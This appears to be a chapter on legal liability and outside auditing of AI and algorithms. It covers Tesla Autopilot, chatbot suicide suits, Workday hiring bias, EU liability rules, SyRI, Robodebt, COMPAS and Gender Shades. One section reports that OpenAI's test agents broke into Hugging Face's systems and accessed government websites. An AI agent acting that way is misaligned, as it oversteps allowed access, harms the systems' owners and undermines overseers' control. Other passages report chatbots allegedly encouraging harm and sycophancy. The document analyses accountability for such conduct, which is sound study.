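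Defendants can argue that they owed no duty of care. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

### Defective products

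Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but she need not prove that the maker was careless. According to the lecture slides in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), most US states recognise claims for manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in an individual item, so this type of claim rarely applies to software, where every copy is the same. Most claims about machine learning systems therefore concern design or warnings.

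In many states, the victim proves a design defect by showing that the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. This is difficult with a statistical model such as the tumour detector, because one missed tumour does not show that it is defective. The patient would need to show that a better detector was feasible, perhaps by comparing versions the company tested and rejected, and that it would have caught her tumour.

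*Benavides v. Tesla* avoided some of this difficulty because the alleged defects were mostly choices that people at Tesla had made. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive.

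On 1 August 2025, a Miami jury found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent, and valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. In Florida each party at fault generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of this, plus $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that defends companies, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable in a wrongful-death case tied directly to Autopilot. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

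After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. The Miami jury could blame the driver and still make the company pay, which makes a civil court less likely to turn the driver into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But the case against the company depended on evidence from inside the car. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key crash data, but that a hacker working for the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer.

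The verdict may still be overturned on appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) to any duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry, and it lists the appeal as pending. A Florida state senator also tried to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems, but Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March.

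### Chatbots and the deaths of teenagers

A chatbot is less clearly a product than a car is. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot modelled on a television character. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge's May 2025 ruling that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from ideas or expression within it.

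This distinction may be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever a user believes is harder to classify, because training produces it but it appears only in what the chatbot writes. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces the same reasoning to suits over social media, in which plaintiffs challenged endless feeds and notifications rather than the posts themselves. Social media companies mostly show what other people wrote, whereas a chatbot's developer trained the system that writes the replies.

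No jury will decide these questions in Garcia's case. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the companies had agreed in principle to settle it along with several similar suits. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling on design is still useful to other plaintiffs, but the court decided only that the claims could go ahead.

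Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* alleges a defective design and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The parents could therefore still win by proving negligence even if the court finds that ChatGPT is not a product.

OpenAI's main defence concerns causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a filing in which the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Plaintiffs in these cases have unusually good evidence of what the system wrote, because the conversations often survive, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. However,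 a court need not find that ChatGPT was the only cause to hold OpenAI liable, and the conversations could have made things worse even if Adam was already vulnerable.

California's courts have grouped such suits so that one judge can manage them together. National Law Review counted 12 in February 2026, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 by 1 December. State governments can also sue on their own. Eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

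### When a vendor acts for an employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The victim has to prove that the employee committed a wrong and that it was closely enough connected with the job. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which its owner would be vicariously liable. That is probably why Rivers treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the company's website.

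The law of agency is more useful against a vendor. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose recruitment software many large employers use, and says he was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday replied that it employed neither him nor anyone at the firms he had applied to.

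In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because US discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. On this reasoning, the payroll applicant could sue the vendor as well as the hospital, because the vendor's tool rejected her with no human involved. A vendor whose tool only sorts applications for a recruiter to read would have a better defence.

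Mobley still has to prove discrimination. US law allows two main kinds of claim. For disparate treatment, he would have to show that someone meant to treat applicants differently because of a trait such as race, which is difficult when a model learned the pattern and nobody chose it. For disparate impact, he must identify a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever anyone intended. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. Mobley can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer as well. In age cases, the employer only needs to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

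Suppose the hospital's tool passes 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, because more women take time off to care for relatives. Women pass at 70 per cent of the men's rate, below the 80 per cent that US agencies have long used as a rough warning sign. The payroll applicant has a possible claim for sex discrimination, although the law does not protect people with career gaps as such. But she needs figures for everyone who applied to support it, and she knows only her own result.

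A group claim can help with this. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join Mobley's age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that she saw the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy they could all challenge, even if its effects varied between employers. Workday later argued that the age statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive says two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The age claim survived, and more than 15,000 people have joined.

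On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI features ever scored them, because each employer chooses which features to switch on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also says applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

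Workday's last argument is weaker than it looks, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Both groups of employers would therefore produce such reports even if the software were badly biased. A useful test would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants, with and without the features. Nobody can make that comparison without the missing age data, and this is a serious problem for Mobley. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

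### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union has tried to make some of these things easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A developer can also be liable if a defect arises after the sale because of an update, or because the developer failed to supply a necessary security update. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective, so the maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability merely by pointing out that the lift had changed since it left the factory.

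The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

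The most important presumption for AI applies when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove a defect or a causal link. If she shows that either is likely, the court must presume it, and the company then has to disprove it. A patient whose tumour the detector missed might use this rule if experts could not work out why it had failed, although she would still need some evidence that a defect was likely. Much will depend on how much evidence courts require, which they have not had time to settle.

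The directive would also have divided the payment in *Benavides* differently. Under the directive, when a defect and a third party's carelessness both cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can try to recover part of it from the third party. Based on the Miami jury's figures, Tesla would have owed about $129 million for the victims' losses but no punitive damages, which the directive does not provide.

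The directive would not help the payroll applicant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. It also does not cover the hospital's decision to set the cut-off at 70, unless the hospital had altered the tool so much that the law treated the hospital as a manufacturer.

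A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. It covered claims that depend on someone's fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools. A court would also have presumed that the hospital's fault caused the tool's output if the claimant showed that the hospital had broken a relevant duty of care, that this had probably influenced the output, and that the output had harmed her. She would still have needed a claim under national law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

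Each member state must write the Product Liability Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a state misses that deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but victims generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Victims in different countries may therefore have different rights at first.

### Blaming the machine in court

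Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, and California has now banned a version of that argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A related Connecticut rule bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims from 1 October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

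The California law only removes the defence that "the AI did it". It doesn't create a new right to sue, and the plaintiff still has to prove every part of an existing claim. The defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A developer may therefore be able to avoid responsibility by arguing that it could not have foreseen what the AI would do, which would leave the same responsibility gap. But this argument at least lets the court ask what the developer knew and tested.

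Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about those tools. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which deals with audits and transparency, had not advanced by September 2026, according to MLex (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

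### Who answered for OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has called such incidents a "warning shot". Nobody disputes that the agents were OpenAI's, so this should be a fairly simple case for accountability.

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim, but it did not sue. It asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* describes the demand for records as part of a call for "radical transparency". A court could have ordered OpenAI to hand over relevant records, but without a lawsuit Hugging Face had to rely on goodwill and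 publicity.

Public officials were the next to demand answers. Mack's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026) reported in August that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its evidence. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman in September (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Hawley opened his own inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The company had until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026). Senators can question a company in public, but they cannot fine it or award damages.

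OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' behaviour itself. On 25 September it disclosed that they had accessed public information on Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. It said it had found no access to non-public SEC information. The company deserves credit for the disclosure, but outsiders had to rely on its account of what the review found.

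The first lawsuit to test Assembly Bill 316 on these facts came from a non-profit whose own systems the agents had not touched. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group cites the new statute to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The part of the computer crime law the group relies on covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes others to do so. That will be difficult to prove, because Assembly Bill 316 does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

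In November, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI and four other developers under California's law against unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July breach until days after it happened. The groups are asking for a court order to change how the companies behave, not for compensation. Both suits are at an early stage.

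OpenAI has faced questions from its victim, state prosecutors, senators and campaigners within four months, far more scrutiny than most companies get after a software failure. The weak point is what Bovens would call judgement. The questioners with the strongest reasons to ask had the least access to information, and the company that suffered the loss preferred not to use the one forum that could have made OpenAI both disclose its records and pay.

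### Paying afterwards or checking beforehand

Liability has a big advantage over inspection, because it gives companies a reason to take care even when no inspector understands their technology. A vendor knows more about its tool than any regulator. If it expects to pay for the harm the tool causes, it should look for the cheapest way to prevent that harm, including harm that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. A regulator who checks every tool before sale might delay useful products and still miss dangerous ones.

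In 1984, the American economist Steven Shavell set out when liability makes companies take enough care. A company compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it expects the precaution to save. If some victims never sue, or the damages exceed what the company can pay, it will take too little care. Shavell thought that liability works best when companies know more than regulators about the risks, and that safety rules are better when companies could escape suits or could not afford to pay. He concluded that society often needs both.

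Hiring tools show how a company can escape lawsuits. Suppose the career-gap penalty wrongly rejects 1,000 people and costs each of them $5,000, or $5 million in total. The vendor should remove the penalty, since doing so would cost only $200,000. But if only one victim in a hundred finds out, sues and wins, the vendor expects to pay $50,000, so it saves money by leaving the penalty in place. The dispute over whether Mobley's group can stay together matters so much because few people would spend years suing over one rejection, but 15,000 people together can afford lawyers and experts.

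The most capable AI models raise the other problem, because they might cause more damage than any company could pay for. According to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of an award above that amount gives it no further reason to take care. Compensation also does little for people killed in a disaster. There is a strong case for checking models before harms of this kind occur, even if the inspectors are imperfect.

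Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a vendor tests its tool for bias and finds some, a plaintiff's lawyer may later use the report to show that the vendor knew, so a manager might prefer not to run the test. Courts can reduce this temptation by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. The EU's presumptions against companies that withhold evidence also help a little, but they cannot make a company produce results it never collected. Mandatory testing could ensure that those results exist. If the law had required Workday's customers to record how their tools treated older applicants, Mobley's expert might have had some age data to analyse.

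## Which outsiders can check an algorithm, and what gives them authority?

Outsiders who check an algorithm can have very different powers. Mobley's lawyers could demand records from Workday because they had taken it to court. A journalist who suspected the same software of age bias could not demand records, but she could start investigating immediately, without a client or a judge's permission.

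### Five questions about a checker

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit schemes in fields such as finance, organic food, medical devices and nursing homes. They found that "third-party audit" covers a wide range of arrangements. They warn that an audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may look at, and has to do little about the results.

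Outside checkers differ in who appoints them, who pays them, what access they can compel, whether they may publish, and what happens after a finding. These differences distinguish the arrangements better than their labels do. The table shows the usual arrangements, though they vary by country.

| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | Access it can compel | May it publish? | What follows from a finding |
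|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Government or parliament | Taxpayers, or fees from the industry | Records and explanations within its legal remit | Usually, except for trade secrets | Orders and fines, which the company can appeal |
| Court or tribunal | The state | Taxpayers and the parties | Relevant documents and testimony, once someone brings a case | Usually, but some tribunals keep decisions private | A binding order, often for the parties only |
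| Ombudsman or public audit office | Parliament or government | Taxpayers | Government files and officials | Yes, usually in a report to parliament | Recommendations |
| Auditor hired under a legal duty | Usually the auditee | Usually the auditee | Whatever the law specifies | Often only a summary | A regulator or customer may act on it |
| Invited evaluator | The auditee | The auditee, a funder or nobody | None | On agreed terms | Whatever the auditee decides |
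| Uninvited outsider (journalist, academic, affected group) | Nobody | An employer, donors or readers | Very little, mostly public records | Yes, at its own legal risk | Publicity, and evidence for others to use |

The law now requires some platforms and employers to hire auditors, and a few AI developers have invited assessors to work inside the company. These checkers may see far more than a journalist, but the company has more say over what they publish. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment scheme could protect AI companies more than the public.

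Legal authority does not guarantee a good check either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. Raji and colleagues add that the US drug regulator has largely relied on companies' own tests of medical AI, which often used limited historical data.

### SyRI: a court rules on a model it never saw

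When the state deploys an algorithm, it is subject to human rights law and to scrutiny by parliaments and ombudsmen. The Dutch government built SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for welfare fraud. From 2015, municipalities could use it to link official records on residents' work, taxes, debts, housing, education, fines and health insurance, and to pick out people for investigation. They used it only in poor areas, which the government called "problem neighbourhoods". The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree but kept the risk model secret.

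Before SyRI began, two official advisers, the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, which reviews draft laws, told the government that the proposal was too vague and did not justify such a large intrusion. Neither could block it. Parliament could have, but both houses passed the legislation without a debate, apparently because SyRI looked like an administrative tool.

Late in 2016, a coalition of civil society groups filed a freedom of information request about SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system. The government released some documents but withheld those that would have explained the model, so the coalition sued in March 2018. It recruited two well-known writers as fellow plaintiffs, partly so that someone could explain the case on a popular talk show. Residents of two Rotterdam districts protested against the use of SyRI there, and the mayor cancelled the city's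 project in July 2019. The newspaper *De Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not detected any fraud.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But they never received the model and could not tell how it worked or whether anyone had validated it, and neither could a person it flagged. They counted this secrecy among the reasons the state had failed to justify the intrusion. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

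This reasoning should help other people who face a secret government system, because the state's secrecy weakens its own case. It would not help the payroll applicant much against a private vendor, since the Convention mainly binds public bodies. The court reviewed the legislation, not the software, so it never established whether SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also left to politicians the question of whether the state should profile poor neighbourhoods at all. In 2024 the Dutch Senate passed a wider law on sharing data between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

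### Robodebt: the right answer, in private

In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government applied a faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people, using no machine learning or secret model. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months without any income, and reported all this correctly. The calculation would still assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so the system would flag her for hidden income. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years before.

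Government lawyers had the first chance to stop the scheme. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that using averages in this way did not fit the legislation. But the scheme went ahead in 2015, and the agency automated it the following year.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, Robodebt, in early 2017 after many complaints. In April, the Ombudsman recommended clearer letters and more help for people who disputed their debts, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. Even with full information, the Ombudsman could only have recommended that the scheme stop. A Senate committee recommended suspending it that June, but the government kept it running.

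The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard individual appeals, had already reached the right answer. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove that someone owed money. He ruled the same way in later cases before his appointment ended that year. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and each one settled only one person's debt. The government could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which did publish its decisions, but it accepted its losses in private and kept sending letters to everyone else.

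In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The agency recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. On 19 November, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. On 27 November the court declared Amato's debt invalid, with the government's consent.

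Amato's case covered one person, and a class action dealt with the others. The judge who approved its settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded A$751 million and paid a further A$112 million, without admitting liability.

The victims still had no proper explanation of how this had happened. A royal commission, a temporary public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, began work in August 2022. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It could not punish anyone itself, so it had to refer individuals to other bodies. A later inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. The commission's evidence also led the victims to reopen their class action, and in September 2025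 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

Carney was independent and had all the information he needed, but nobody outside the case learned what he decided. The royal commission could make everything public, but it came nearly three years after the scheme ended. If the tribunal had published its first-level decisions, lawyers for other claimants could have cited them in 2017, and the government would have found it much harder to continue the scheme.

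### COMPAS: an audit and its reply

Journalists and academics cannot order anyone to stop using an algorithm, so their audits show what evidence and publicity can do without legal force. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. This tool, from a company then called Northpointe, scores American defendants on their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica did not have the formula, but it used a public records request to get the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

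Among the defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among people whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. A judge could therefore read such a rating in much the same way for either group, which Northpointe regarded as the proper test of fairness.

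Both sides had calculated correctly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how their measures are connected:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. In ProPublica's data, p was about 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. Putting in the other figures gives false positive rates of about 0.44 and 0.23, which match ProPublica's results apart from rounding. When p differs between two groups, an imperfect tool with the same PPV for both cannot also have the same FPR and FNR for both.

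So someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and neither the vendor nor the newsroom had the authority to do that for the courts. ProPublica's measure seems more relevant to a defendant whom a judge might needlessly keep in jail. A deeper problem with both measures is that they count new charges as reoffending, and police may be quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct.

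ProPublica also released its data, so others could look for mistakes. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom its two-year cut-off should have excluded. The error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 per cent, but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates. Diakopoulos points out that a company has less room to contest an audit's implications when it cannot find fault with the method.

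The audit has had much more influence on researchers than on the product. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, as long as they received written warnings about its limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. Northpointe, which became Equivant in 2017, kept selling it.

### Gender Shades: does naming companies work?

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) had a more direct effect on the companies it named. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three commercial systems that guess whether a person is male or female. The systems were wrong at most 0.8 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women Microsoft's was wrong 20.8 per cent of the time, the Chinese system Face++ 34.5 per cent and IBM's 34.7 per cent.

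In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested whether publishing these figures had made a difference. They ran the three systems on the same photographs again in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, 4.1 per cent for Face++ and 17.0 per cent for IBM. They also tested systems from two companies that the first study had not named, and the error rate for the same group was 31.4 per cent for Amazon and 22.5 per cent for Kairos.

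This is unusually good evidence that an audit changed something, though it falls short of a controlled experiment. The first round did not test Amazon or Kairos on these photographs, so their systems might have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for, so some of their gains might not carry over to other faces. But if industry-wide improvement explained the gains, Amazon's error rate should not have been about 20 times Microsoft's.

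*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits Gender Shades with leading to fairer systems, and that audit's influence spread beyond the three companies. NIST published its first large study of demographic differences in face recognition in December 2019. Some of the software it tested falsely matched Asian and African American faces up to 100 times as often as white ones. In 2020 IBM left the general face recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police. Those decisions came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were only partly responsible. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender.

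Companies can also use a better score as advertising. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, boasted of perfect accuracy for every demographic group under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Accuracy was not the main complaint against the company, which was about how it had obtained its photographs.

### Closed doors and legal threats

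Gender Shades was possible because anyone could pay to use the systems it tested. Researchers who study social media need data that the platforms control, and they have been losing access to it. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce report that found researchers still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

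Outsiders who check an algorithm at a company's invitation can do so only as long as its management allows. Twitter once welcomed such checks. In 2020 its users noticed that its photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces. The company released the code and offered prizes to outsiders who could find bias in it, and its own researchers confirmed the problem. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the team behind that work lost their jobs.

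Outsiders can collect data without permission by using automated programs or volunteers' browsers, but most platforms' terms of service forbid this. Raji and colleagues list several researchers who faced legal pressure from companies. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to a New York University team that was studying its advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society organisations that had investigated it.

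American researchers have also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In 2020 a federal court held that violating a website's terms to test for discrimination was not a crime under the act, and a year later the Supreme Court read the act narrowly in another case. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but testing a hiring tool for bias may not count as security research. Companies can also still sue researchers for breach of contract or close their accounts.

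Safe harbours would remove more of the risk. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds for generative AI in 2024, and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those people's accounts from suspension, because it can be hard for a company to tell someone testing whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions from someone who wants to use them.

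Companies reasonably object that anyone can claim to be a researcher. One academic used a quiz app to collect data on Facebook users and their friends, then passed data on up to 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. But if the company decides who is acting in good faith, it can exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal. A safe harbour also doesn't provide any data, so it protects only people who have found another way to get some.

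### Article 40: a right to ask

The European Union has given some researchers a legal right to platform data. The strictest rules in its Digital Services Act apply to services that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to this group in August 2026, and it can fine the companies that run such services up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

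Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. A researcher who wants data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, applies directly to the platform. For internal data, she needs approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator. Most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually decides. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out the criteria. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure and publish her results free of charge. She must also show that she needs the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, or what platforms are doing to reduce one. If she qualifies, the regulator makes the request on her behalf, and the platform can ask for changes to protect security or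 trade secrets.

Researchers have been able to apply for public data since 2023. X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Approved researchers may still receive less than an ordinary user sees on the screen, because the platforms decide which formats, accounts and historical records to include. The Commission has enforced this part of the law, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers.

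Qualified researchers have been able to request access to internal data since 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data*, 2025). They had submitted 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), but none had obtained any data by then (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Regulators had still not approved an application by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

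*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) predicted that the first requests would be slow because academics care most about method and independence, while regulators and data protection officers worry about liability. Even so, nearly eleven months without one approval is a poor start. A study of an election or a new recommendation system may have little practical use by the time the data arrives.

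The applicant must also specify which data she needs, and show that she needs no more, without having seen what the platform holds. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that researchers may lack the knowledge to do this because platforms have denied them broader access. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data to help, but Weller called these superficial. As one fix, *Puppets or partners?* recommends a minimum list of data that every platform must provide.

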